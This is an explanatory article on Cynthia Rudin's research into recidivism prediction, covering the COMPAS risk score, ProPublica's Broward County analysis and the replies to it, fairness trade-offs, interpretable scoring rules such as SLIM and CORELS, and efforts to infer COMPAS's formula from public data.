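# Cynthia Rudin's lab on recidivism prediction, COMPAS and secret risk scores

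## Risk scores in court and the 2016 dispute over COMPAS

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who builds prediction models simple enough for a person to read and check. Her group argues that American courts do not need COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, because short public rules predict about as well. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) added that the long argument over the score's racial fairness had missed a more basic fault, which is that nobody outside the company can check the calculation.

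Recidivism means a return to crime. Researchers usually measure it as a new arrest within two or three years, because arrests leave records, unlike undetected crimes. Judges look at recidivism scores before trial, when they decide whether to release or hold a defendant. They may see the scores again at sentencing, a use that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Michigan has a handbook on the scores in presentence reports, the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017). Parole boards use the scores to decide on release, and probation officers use them to decide how closely to watch someone.

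Risk scores go back at least to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois parolees one point for each favorable fact in their files. Later scales worked in much the same way, with items for criminal history or mental illness. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a 2010 study from Florida State University, records the standard complaint that these scales had little theory behind them and that professionals had set the weights by agreement instead of estimating them from data.

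### What COMPAS computes

Northpointe, a company later renamed equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998 and has revised it since. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, a service of the US Justice Department, lists it as a proprietary tool with 137 items that requires an interview and takes an hour to complete. The items cover the person's criminal record, family, friends, housing, work, leisure and attitudes. One item is about how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage.

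Two of the resulting scores matter for this dispute, one for general recidivism (any new offense) and one for violent recidivism. Each starts as a raw score. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the violent formula as a weighted sum of five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales called History of Violence, Vocation/Education and History of Noncompliance. A subscale is an intermediate score that combines several questionnaire items. Higher ages lower the sum, and higher subscale scores raise it. The formula shows the weights only as the letter *w*, without their values.

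A worked example in the guide gives a rough idea of the missing numbers. A 51-year-old man has five earlier arrests for offenses such as assault and domestic violence, which put him in the top tenth on History of Violence. But he was first arrested at 33 and has no record of noncompliance, and his violent risk score is 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8.

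How much of the questionnaire goes into the risk scores is disputed. Rudin's group says COMPAS uses up to 137 variables. equivant rejected that number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 statement about a different study. It said that most of the items measure needs, which guide treatment and supervision, and that the risk score has "six inputs only". In the 2012 guide, Northpointe counts 25 items behind the general score and 28 behind the violent one. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a single input can be a subscale of a dozen questions.

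The software then converts the raw score to a decile score, a rank from 1 to 10 against a norm group, which is a reference population such as men on probation. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The middle deciles cover narrow ranges of raw scores. In the guide's composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw general scores ran from −2.84 to 1.87, but a raw score of −0.5 gives a decile of 4 and 0.3 gives an 8. A decile is only a rank, so Northpointe warns that a low one may not mean low risk if the norm group is very violent.

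The owner of COMPAS publishes what the scales mean, which inputs go into them, and where the decile cuts fall. It also publishes accuracy figures. Studies in Michigan, New York and California found AUCs of 0.65 to 0.74. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random person with a new arrest above a random person without one, and guessing would give 0.5. The owner withholds the weights and the arithmetic of the subscales. Rudin and colleagues write that, for the subscales, the documentation lists only which items belong to each. A defendant can learn that youth raises the score but not by how much, and cannot recompute the score. Rudin calls any such model a black box, a term she uses for formulas that are either secret or too complicated for people to understand.

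### ProPublica's study of Broward County

The public dispute began on May 23, 2016, when the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article reporting that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The reporters explained their methods separately in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS for pretrial release decisions, and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records up to April 1, 2016. In a check of 400 cases, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

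They could compare scores with outcomes for 7,214 people. They treated a medium or high score as a flag and counted two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* a new arrest who had been flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* a new arrest who had not been flagged, and the true positive rate is the share of that same group who had been.

Of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had been flagged, a false positive rate of 44.8 percent. For white defendants, the count was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5 percent. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 47.7 percent of white defendants had scored low, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants. The score for violent crime showed a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white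 defendants. It was also a poor predictor, since only a fifth of the people it flagged had a new arrest for a violent crime.

Black and white defendants differ in age and criminal record, so ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression, which estimated the odds of a medium or high general score from race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior offenses, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor, and whether a new arrest followed within two years. Youth was the strongest predictor. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

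The 45 percent figure applies to the model's reference case, a man between 25 and 45 who is charged with a felony, has no priors and is not arrested afterward. Under the published coefficients, such a man has about an 18 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. The relative gap is smaller for someone whose record already makes a high score likely.

### Northpointe's reply, and an error in the data

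Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and its public notice of the critique, *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. The company's main argument started from the score instead of the outcome. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how often flagged people are arrested again, a share that statisticians call the positive predictive value, or PPV. By ProPublica's own counts, it was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so flags were, if anything, slightly more often right for Black defendants.

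Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers from outside the company, reached the same view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), which compared rearrest rates within each band of the score. The rates were 29 percent for white and 35 percent for Black defendants among low scorers, 53 and 56 percent among medium scorers, and 73 and 75 percent among high scorers. This roughly satisfies calibration, which requires that people with the same score are rearrested at about the same rate whatever their group.

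Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, so ProPublica should not have tested them on pretrial defendants. I think ProPublica was the wrong party to blame for this.

 Broward County was already using those scales on people awaiting trial, and ProPublica tested them in the setting where they affected people's liberty.

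ProPublica replied to Northpointe point by point. Northpointe had charged that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positives. ProPublica answered that the disparity grew when only high scores counted, with Black defendants who had no new arrest then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. That answer is sound, but ProPublica was wrong to argue from likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, 1.61 for Black and 2.23 for white defendants) that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own tables, 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change an estimate of risk, and the estimates before the flag were different for the two groups.

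Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that both camps had overlooked. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* plots the defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. Anyone screened after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out of the two-year file, but ProPublica left out only those with no new arrest. The file therefore had 998 too many recidivists, which raised its rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

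| | Black, ProPublica | White, ProPublica | Black, corrected by Barenstein | White, corrected by Barenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,139 | 2,132 |
| Rearrest rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 48.8% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

The correction barely changes ProPublica's headline numbers. The false positive rate stays the same because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely moves because the recidivists who were removed had much the same scores as those who remained. Northpointe's preferred measure worsens more. Across all defendants, 48 percent of those flagged had no new arrest, up from 39 percent in the uncorrected data. The gap in PPV between the groups also widens, from four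 points to six. Flores and colleagues used the same faulty data, so the rearrest rates they reported for each band are also too high.

### Why both sides could be right

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent of the people a risk score flags have a new arrest (a positive predictive value, PPV, of 0.6), and the score fails to flag 40 percent of those who will have one (a false negative rate, FNR, of 0.4). Only the rearrest rate differs between the groups.

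Among 1,000 people in the first group, half will be rearrested, and the score flags 300 of those 500. If those 300 make up 60 percent of everyone flagged, the score flags 500 people in total. That includes 200 of the 500 people who are not rearrested, so the false positive rate is 0.40. Among 1,000 people in the second group, 40 percent will be rearrested, and the score flags 240 of those 400. If those 240 are also 60 percent of everyone flagged, the score flags 400 people in total. That includes 160 of the 600 people who are not rearrested, so the false positive rate is about 0.27.

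In general, with *p* for a group's rearrest rate and FPR for its false positive rate,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, whatever method produced it. If two groups have different values of *p*, a score with equal PPV and equal false negative rates must have unequal false positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone. Barenstein cites Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg among the researchers who worked out such conflicts between fairness measures after the ProPublica article.

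The Broward figures fit the formula. Replacing the Black rearrest rate with the white one, while keeping ProPublica's PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants, lowers their false positive rate from 45 percent to 27, most of the way to the white figure of 23.5. So most of the gap follows from the difference in rearrest rates. A court could close the gap by requiring a higher score to flag Black defendants, but a flag would then mean a different level of risk depending on race, which Northpointe said a fair score must avoid.

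Rearrest rates may themselves be biased. An arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the defendant does, so a score can match arrests perfectly while carrying over any bias in them. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who studied another risk score and said that bias in the justice system might distort "the measurement of 'true' recidivism". Flores and colleagues grant that the system may be biased against poor minorities, but argue that a score could still improve on the unaided judgment it replaces.

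ProPublica's regression controlled for whether each person had a new arrest, which was supposed to account for the difference in rearrest rates. This control is weaker than it sounds because a man with a 20 percent risk and a man with a 60 percent risk may both go two years without an arrest. The regression then treats them as alike on that factor, although a good score would separate them. The race coefficient could therefore reflect an effect of race, questionnaire answers missing from the public data, or age differences within the three broad age bands. Rudin's group later criticized the regression's treatment of age.

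## Short public scoring rules that match complex models, 2015 to 2018

Rudin's group was working on recidivism before ProPublica's article appeared. Criminologists were then debating whether good predictions require modern machine learning. In 2013, Berk and Bleich argued that methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were substantially more accurate than older statistical methods. Tollenaar and van der Heijden found that machine learning had no real advantage over logistic regression. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, a 2015 preprint published in 2017, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin asked whether a rule short enough to work out by hand could predict as well as either type of model.

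### Scoring systems for released prisoners

The data came from a Justice Department database covering 38,624 people for three years after they left prison in 1994. They came from 15 states, which together released about two-thirds of all US prisoners that year. Zeng and colleagues dropped unusual cases, such as escapes and sentences of under a year, which left 33,796 people. They turned each record into 48 yes-or-no inputs, such as "five or more prior arrests". The inputs included sex but not race. The database has no employment or family history and almost nothing on education, so the models rely mainly on age and criminal record.

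The study covered six outcomes, from arrest for any offense to arrest for murder or manslaughter. For each outcome, it compared nine methods at 19 settings each, for a total of 1,026 models. It trained each model on two-thirds of the people and tested it on the remaining third.

Eight of the methods were standard ones, including random forests and gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees. The ninth was the group's own Supersparse Linear Integer Model, or SLIM. It produces a scoring system, meaning a model that adds a few whole-number points and predicts an arrest if the sum exceeds a threshold. To choose the points, SLIM looks for the smallest value of

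(W⁺ × missed arrests + W⁻ × false alarms) / N + C₀ × number of terms + ε × total size of the points

Here N is the number of people, and W⁺ and W⁻ are the weights on the two kinds of error. A term is an input with nonzero points. Zeng and colleagues set C₀ so low that SLIM never drops a term if doing so would add an error. The last penalty, ε, is even smaller and only breaks ties. Doubling every point value and the threshold leaves all predictions unchanged, and ε makes SLIM pick the version with the smaller numbers.

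SLIM limits each rule to at most eight terms, each worth a whole number of points from −10 to 10. These limits make the search for a rule an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Most statistical methods avoid such problems by minimizing a smoother stand-in for the error count and, if they need whole numbers, rounding afterward. SLIM counts the actual errors, which takes much more computing. Zeng and colleagues ran the solver for four hours on a computing cluster, then spent less than a minute adjusting the points of the 500 best candidates. In theory, the time for a full solution can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

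The weights on the two kinds of error always add up to 2. When both are 1, SLIM minimizes the number of mistakes. When failing to predict an arrest has a weight of 1.5 and a false alarm has a weight of 0.5, the first error counts three times as much, so SLIM flags more people. Using 19 settings gives 19 rules, and plotting their true positive rates against their false positive rates traces the ROC curve. A court worried about wrongful detention and an agency that provides social services can choose different points on the curve.

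One of the resulting rules predicts an arrest for any offense if the score is greater than 1:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +2 |
| A prior arrest for a misdemeanor | +1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A man who leaves prison at 22 with six prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanor, scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the rule predicts an arrest. A man of 45 with two prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanor, scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the rule predicts none. Anyone can also see where the score jumps. A man of 30 with four prior arrests, including one for a misdemeanor, scores 1, and the rule predicts no arrest. A fifth prior arrest would raise his score to 3 and change the prediction.

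In the test, the rule flagged 76.6 percent of the people who had a new arrest and 44.5 percent of those who did not. Across the database, 59 percent of people had a new arrest. At that rate, 590 of every 1,000 people would have a new arrest. The rule would correctly flag about 452 of them and wrongly flag about 182 of the other 410. If a parole board refused release to everyone with a flag, those 182 people would stay in prison even though they would not have had a new arrest. Zeng and colleagues write that sentencing needs a low false positive rate, and they suggest rules like this one for screening.

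More complicated models did little better on most outcomes:

| New arrest within three years for | Share of people | AUC, SLIM | AUC, best other method | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offense | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drug offense | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
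| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Fatal violence, the crime that worries parole boards most, is the clear exception to the claim that simple rules match complex ones. However, only about 240 people in the whole database had such an arrest, so the test had few cases, and in cross-validation on the training data SLIM trailed the best method by only 0.02.

Each AUC describes the curve through 19 separate yes-or-no models, so the 0.72 belongs to a family of SLIM rules, not to the five-line rule alone. The design also put random forests at a disadvantage. A forest gives each person a share of votes, and a user could move the cutoff on that share, but Zeng and colleagues retrained the forest at each setting and kept only its yes-or-no answers. That probably explains part of its poor performance on rare crimes. The yes-or-no inputs also slightly reduced the other methods' performance.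 With exact ages and counts, random forests and boosting reached 0.75 for any arrest, 0.03 above SLIM. That is a small but real loss for a parole board to accept in exchange for a rule it can read.

### The Rashomon set

Zeng and colleagues link the near ties to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. On many data sets, many different models predict about equally well. Rudin's group calls these models the Rashomon set. A large set may well include a model that people can read, although finding it can be hard. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for every problem.

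A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because models with similar accuracy can disagree about individuals. The same study includes a second five-line model for predicting any arrest, built with Lasso, a form of logistic regression that drops weak inputs. Its true positive rate of 70.9 percent and false positive rate of 43.8 percent are close to SLIM's. But the two models would disagree about a 22-year-old man whose only prior arrest was for burglary and who was first locked up at 20. SLIM gives him 2 points for his age, which is enough to flag him. The Lasso model gives him 0.15 for his age at first confinement and 0.09 for a property arrest. His total of 0.24 is below its threshold of 0.31, so it doesn't flag him.

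*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports the same problem for groups. Individual models trained on the Broward County data had "radically different group-specific error rates". A designer can therefore look for an accurate model that spreads its errors more evenly across groups. But accuracy alone cannot justify whom a rule flags, since an equally accurate rule would have flagged other people.

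### CORELS and the three-line rule for Broward County

A solver that stops after four hours may not have proved that its rule is the best. This matters for the argument about courts, because a failure to find a good simple model could just mean that the search was poor. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-authored, addressed this problem for another kind of model, the rule list. Its program, CORELS, returns a list of if-then rules and a proof that no other list does better on the training data.

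CORELS minimizes the share of people a rule list misclassifies plus a penalty for each rule, which was 0.005 for Broward County. A rule is therefore kept only if it corrects at least half a percent of all predictions. The program chose from about 122 conditions, each using one or two facts about a defendant. Those conditions can form about 25 billion five-rule lists, too many to score one by one in a reasonable time.

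CORELS uses a method called branch and bound to make the search possible. It starts with an empty list and adds one rule at a time. The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction, so later rules cannot correct an earlier one's mistake. Any longer list with the same beginning must therefore have a total at least as high as the error rate plus the penalty so far. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and gets 33 percent of people wrong, for a total of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. If a two-rule beginning already gets 34 percent wrong, every continuation must total at least 0.34 + 0.010 = 0.350, so CORELS can discard them all without checking them. It also drops rules that cover too few people, and when several orderings of the same rules cover the same people, it keeps only the best. When nothing is left to check, CORELS has proved that no other list has a lower total than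 the best one it found. In the paper's experiments, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and finished the proof within about 10 minutes.

The proof covers only lists made from the candidate conditions, so a model of another kind could still be better. It also does not show how well the list predicts for new defendants, which has to be tested.

For new arrests within two years in Broward County, CORELS found this list:

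1. If the defendant is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The paper's opening example gives the second age band as 21 to 23, but its results list it as 21 to 22, which matches the age groups in the data.

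Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of the people in ProPublica's file. They ran ten rounds, each time training on nine-tenths of the data and testing on the rest. The CORELS lists averaged 66.5 percent accuracy, and COMPAS averaged 66.0 percent when medium and high scores were counted as predictions of recidivism. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points from round to round, so this difference amounts to a tie. None of the eight other algorithms tested, including random forests, was more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

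CORELS also had much the same racial gaps in its errors as COMPAS. The inputs to CORELS were age, sex and criminal history, and when Angelino and colleagues added race, none of the best lists used it. They point out that Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. A gap like the one ProPublica found can therefore arise without race in the formula, and replacing COMPAS with a short public rule would not by itself remove it.

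CORELS had an advantage in this tie because it was trained on Broward County defendants, while Northpointe had developed its recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. The comparison also reduces ten COMPAS deciles to a yes or no, so it cannot show whether the full score separates higher-risk from lower-risk people better than the CORELS rule list does.

Barenstein found an error in ProPublica's file, which kept too many people with new arrests. In the CORELS study, 46 percent of people had a new arrest, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54 percent of the time, and 66 percent accuracy looks like a real improvement. Barenstein's corrected figures for Black and white defendants imply that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, while predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 62 percent of the time. Matching COMPAS's accuracy is therefore a lower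 standard than it seemed in 2017. A score with accuracy this unimpressive can still be useful for ranking people, because accuracy treats a missed arrest and a false alarm as equally bad.

### Two inputs, and equivant's objections

Angelino and colleagues also tried CORELS with only age and prior offenses. All ten rounds produced the same list, which flags anyone with more than three priors and anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

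Dressel and Farid (2018), working outside Rudin's group, soon got a similar result with a linear model. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, they fitted the model to the defendant's age and number of prior convictions and found it "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues took this as confirmation, though they noted that the linear model, unlike their list, needs a calculator.

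Most of the publicity went to the other half of Dressel and Farid's study, in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Sharad Goel, who has built simple risk rules, told The Atlantic that this did not make risk tools worthless (Ed Yong, *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, 2018, republished by Route Fifty). The volunteers saw only seven facts about each defendant, and Goel said that with attention on the right facts "even nonexperts can compete with machine-learning algorithms".

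*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, states in its title that the algorithm beats humans and equals a group of 20 lay people. Lowenkamp and Flores, who co-wrote it, had earlier defended COMPAS against ProPublica. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people on three other data sets. These findings do not show that a long questionnaire predicts better than a two-input formula, because Lin and colleagues were comparing algorithms with people.

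equivant did address the formula. Besides disputing the count of 137 inputs, it objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their two-question scale on the same sample. A model can then fit the accidents of that sample, a fault called overfitting, and look better than it is. The company added that near-equal accuracy confirmed the quality of COMPAS, which met the accepted standard of an AUC of 0.70.

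Dressel and Farid replied, in an email to a reporter whose article the AI Incident Database keeps, that two features match COMPAS however many inputs it uses. I think they are right. If COMPAS has six inputs, the contrast is less dramatic, but the extra ones still didn't visibly improve accuracy in Broward County. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, because a model with two inputs has little capacity to memorize thousands of people, and the two-input CORELS list did as well on defendants outside its training data. equivant's stronger point is that nobody had tried these formulas outside the county that supplied the data. Rudin's group later studied that question with data from Florida and Kentucky. The AUC of 0.70 supports the claim that COMPAS predicts about as well as other tools, which its critics were also saying.

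### Arrests as a measure of crime

SLIM, CORELS and the two-input model all learned from police and court records, and the people who tested COMPAS used such records too. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that the difference between rearrest and reoffending varies with race, because police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others. They also cite research in which the chance that a violent offense leads to an arrest varied with race, so restricting the outcome to violent crime, where arrests are supposedly more reliable, may not fix the problem.

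The same bias enters through the inputs. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". In her experience, three past arrests were weak evidence about a Black man but much stronger evidence about a white man, yet a rule that counts priors treats the two men alike.

Leaving race out of the formula does not solve the problem, because criminal history still carries some information about race. Zeng and colleagues found that adding race to their inputs barely improved predictions. They could also predict race from the original inputs much better than by guessing, though far from perfectly.

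Testing on held-out data cannot expose this kind of bias, because the test uses arrests too. Suppose two 30-year-old men commit the same minor offenses, but police patrol only one man's street heavily. Police arrest him five times and the other man twice. SLIM's rule flags the first man and, if neither has a misdemeanor arrest, gives the second man zero points. Over the next three years both men keep committing the same offenses, but police arrest only the first, so the test counts both predictions as correct. With a public rule, the first man's lawyer can at least see that the number of arrests made the difference, and can ask the judge to consider why he has five.

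## What the lab inferred about COMPAS from public data, 2018 to 2020

A lawyer cannot trace how COMPAS produced a score, because its weights are secret. But Broward County's scores are public, and Rudin and colleagues used them to infer parts of the formula. They posted a first version of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* in 2018 and published the final article in January 2020.

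Rudin and colleagues reject the obvious method of fitting a model that predicts COMPAS scores from age, criminal record and race to see which inputs matter. Too many inputs are missing. If young defendants also have more trouble finding work, the estimated effect of age in a model without the job questions will include the effect of that trouble. The group had ProPublica's data and added probation records from the county clerk. Together these covered all four items in the Criminal Involvement subscale, eight of nine in History of Violence and three of five in History of Noncompliance, but none of the 22 items in Vocation/Education and Substance Abuse.

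### A curve where the guide implies a straight line

The group therefore started with the lowest scores at each age. Northpointe's 2012 guide gives the violent score as a weighted sum in which only the two age terms have a minus sign. It gives no such formula for the general score, but a note under one of its tables describes both scales as "a linear equation".

Consider someone whose first arrest is the current one. Age and age at first arrest are then the same number, and the formula becomes

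raw score = −(w₁ + w₂) × age + subscale terms

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two ages. If this person also has the lowest possible value on every subscale, nobody of the same age can score lower. On a plot of raw scores against age, such people would form the bottom edge, and that edge would be a straight line.

The argument works only if, at most ages, at least one person in the data was first arrested at their current age and has the lowest value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues call this their data assumption. They checked it for the criminal record items they had, and it held, but they could not check it for work, schooling or drug use.

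The bottom edge is a curve. It drops steeply among the youngest defendants and flattens with age. To treat it as the effect of age, the group made three assumptions about the model:

1. The raw score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input.
2. Only the terms for age and age at first arrest can be negative.
3. At any given age, the lowest score belongs to people whose age at first arrest equals their current age and whose subscale terms are zero.

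They then fitted straight segments to the lowest general scores, using 100 people with no known record:

| Age | Lowest general raw score |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |

This gives a score of −1.30 for a man of 20 and −1.86 for a man of 30, a drop of 0.56. Between 50 and 60, the score falls from −2.58 to −2.79, a drop of only 0.21. With a fixed weight on age, both drops would be the same.

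The violent score's curve with age bends more sharply. The score falls by 0.205 points a year until about age 22, but by only 0.026 points a year after 48. At 18, the lowest violent score on the fitted curve is about −1.88. That is in decile 5, a medium score, under the cut points for the composite norm group in Northpointe's guide. If Broward County used similar cut points, an 18-year-old with no earlier record would get a medium score for violence because of age alone.

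Both curves show the joint effect of age and age at first arrest, because the two ages are equal for the people who define the curves. A 40-year-old man first arrested at 18 may have extra points for that early arrest, and subtracting the curve leaves those points in his score.

The data contain more young people than old ones, and a larger group is more likely to include extreme scores. Rudin and colleagues therefore checked whether this imbalance caused the bend in the curve. When they sampled at most 150 people of each age, the curve hardly changed. At many ages, several people also had exactly the same lowest score, as one would expect at a true minimum.

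The missing job and school items are a more serious problem. If almost no 18-year-old has the best possible value for work and schooling, the lowest observed scores at that age are above the true minimum, and a straight line would appear to bend in this way. Rudin and colleagues thought such a systematic effect unlikely because the curve was so smooth.

A commentary by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe, published with the article, makes the fitted curve more believable. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), which answers this and the other commentaries, quotes them as calling the guide's formula "clearly informal" and saying that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. A transformation would replace age with some function of age before applying the weight. Jackson and Mendoza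 did not confirm the fitted curve in the passages quoted, but their objection would make little sense if COMPAS used age untransformed.

The note in the guide may be correct, because statisticians call a model linear if it adds up weighted inputs, even when some inputs are transformed first. But a probation officer who reads the printed formula would reasonably conclude that a year of age counts the same at 20 and at 50.

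### Criminal record

After subtracting the age curve, the group tried to explain the rest of each score from the person's criminal record, but had little success even with flexible methods such as random forests and boosting. When they plotted the remainder of the violent score against History of Violence, they found a clear lower edge, but subtracting that effect too made little difference to the predictions. They concluded that both scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal record. If so, COMPAS might depend more on questionnaire answers about work or money, which are harder to verify and closer to measures of social class.

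Jackson and Mendoza objected that Rudin's group had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. The group's article had predicted that counting either would give similar results. Rudin and colleagues then treated all charges with the same date as one arrest and redrew the plot for the general score. The new plot showed a "somewhat clearer lower bound", and they accepted that cleaner records might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. The claim that criminal record plays a weak role is therefore much less certain than the age curve.

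Northpointe also challenged the group's check on the age curve. The group had compared models with and without current age to see whether any effect of age remained after the subtraction. For the general score, boosting had a typical error of 0.513 raw points without current age and 0.507 with it. But both versions included age at first arrest, which carries much of the same information. The group replied that it could find no dependence on age at first arrest alone. This reply does not fully answer the objection. Northpointe's formula gives age at first arrest its own weight, so failing to find its effect suggests that the reconstruction is missing part of the formula.

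### The test for race

The group next tested whether race helped predict the remainders. Each model already had the available criminal record items and age at first arrest. Adding race cut boosting's typical error from 0.521 to 0.506 raw points for the general score, and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violent score. Three other methods also improved only slightly. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are accounted for.

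The test shows that a model can imitate COMPAS about equally well without race. So the fit of ProPublica's regression, which includes race, does not prove that COMPAS uses race or a stand-in for it. Rudin makes the general point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a second model can reproduce a black box's predictions using different inputs, so it can give a wrong explanation of how the black box works.

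A small improvement in error from adding race to the model does not rule out a meaningful racial gap. For the general score, the average squared error fell by 0.015, from about 0.271 to 0.256. If two groups of equal size differ by an average of *d* points, ignoring the difference adds *d*²/4 to the squared error, so a drop of 0.015 corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 raw points. In the middle of the guide's composite norm group, a decile is only about 0.2 points wide. The estimate is rough, because the data include more than two racial groups and part of the improvement may be overfitting, but it is compatible with an average difference of about one decile between Black and white defendants with similar records.

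Northpointe does not list race among the inputs to the violent score, so such a gap could come from the missing items. Rudin and colleagues reason that the Vocation/Education and Substance Abuse subscales are highly correlated with race. Without the answers behind those subscales, they cannot tell whether COMPAS treats otherwise similar Black and white defendants differently because of their schooling, jobs or drug use.

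Refitting a model without race is also limited because correlated inputs can take over race's role. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici address this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). They search a class of models that imitate the violent COMPAS score well for the ones that rely most and least on race and sex together. The result is a range that reflects how much uncertainty the data leave. It applies to COMPAS only if the class can represent the COMPAS formula well enough, and it does not separate reliance on race from reliance on sex.

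### What remains of ProPublica's findings

The age curve shows a weakness in ProPublica's regression, which used only three broad age bands. The median age at screening was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle band, so the regression treats them as equal. But on the fitted curve, a 27-year-old's general score starts 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old's, which can amount to one or two deciles. The regression may therefore attribute to race a difference that comes from age.

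In their preprint, Rudin and colleagues misdescribed this flaw, writing that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. They corrected this in the published article, where they write that ProPublica grouped ages into three bands.

It is unclear how much of the race effect would remain if age were modeled better. When the group repeated the regression on its own version of the data, the coefficient for Black defendants was 0.521, compared with ProPublica's 0.477. The rerun left out anyone with less than two years of follow-up, so the extra recidivists that Barenstein found in ProPublica's file cannot explain the result. But it kept the three age bands, and the article does not report a regression that replaces them with the fitted curve, which would have been a more direct test.

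Rudin and colleagues also argue that if the regression fails, ProPublica's error rates are no longer good evidence of bias either. They reason that because ProPublica controlled for age and criminal history, it must have thought that a score based only on those factors would be fair. *Machine Bias* does use the regression in roughly this way. ProPublica asks whether prior crimes or the type of crime could explain the disparity, answers "No", and cites the regression as evidence.

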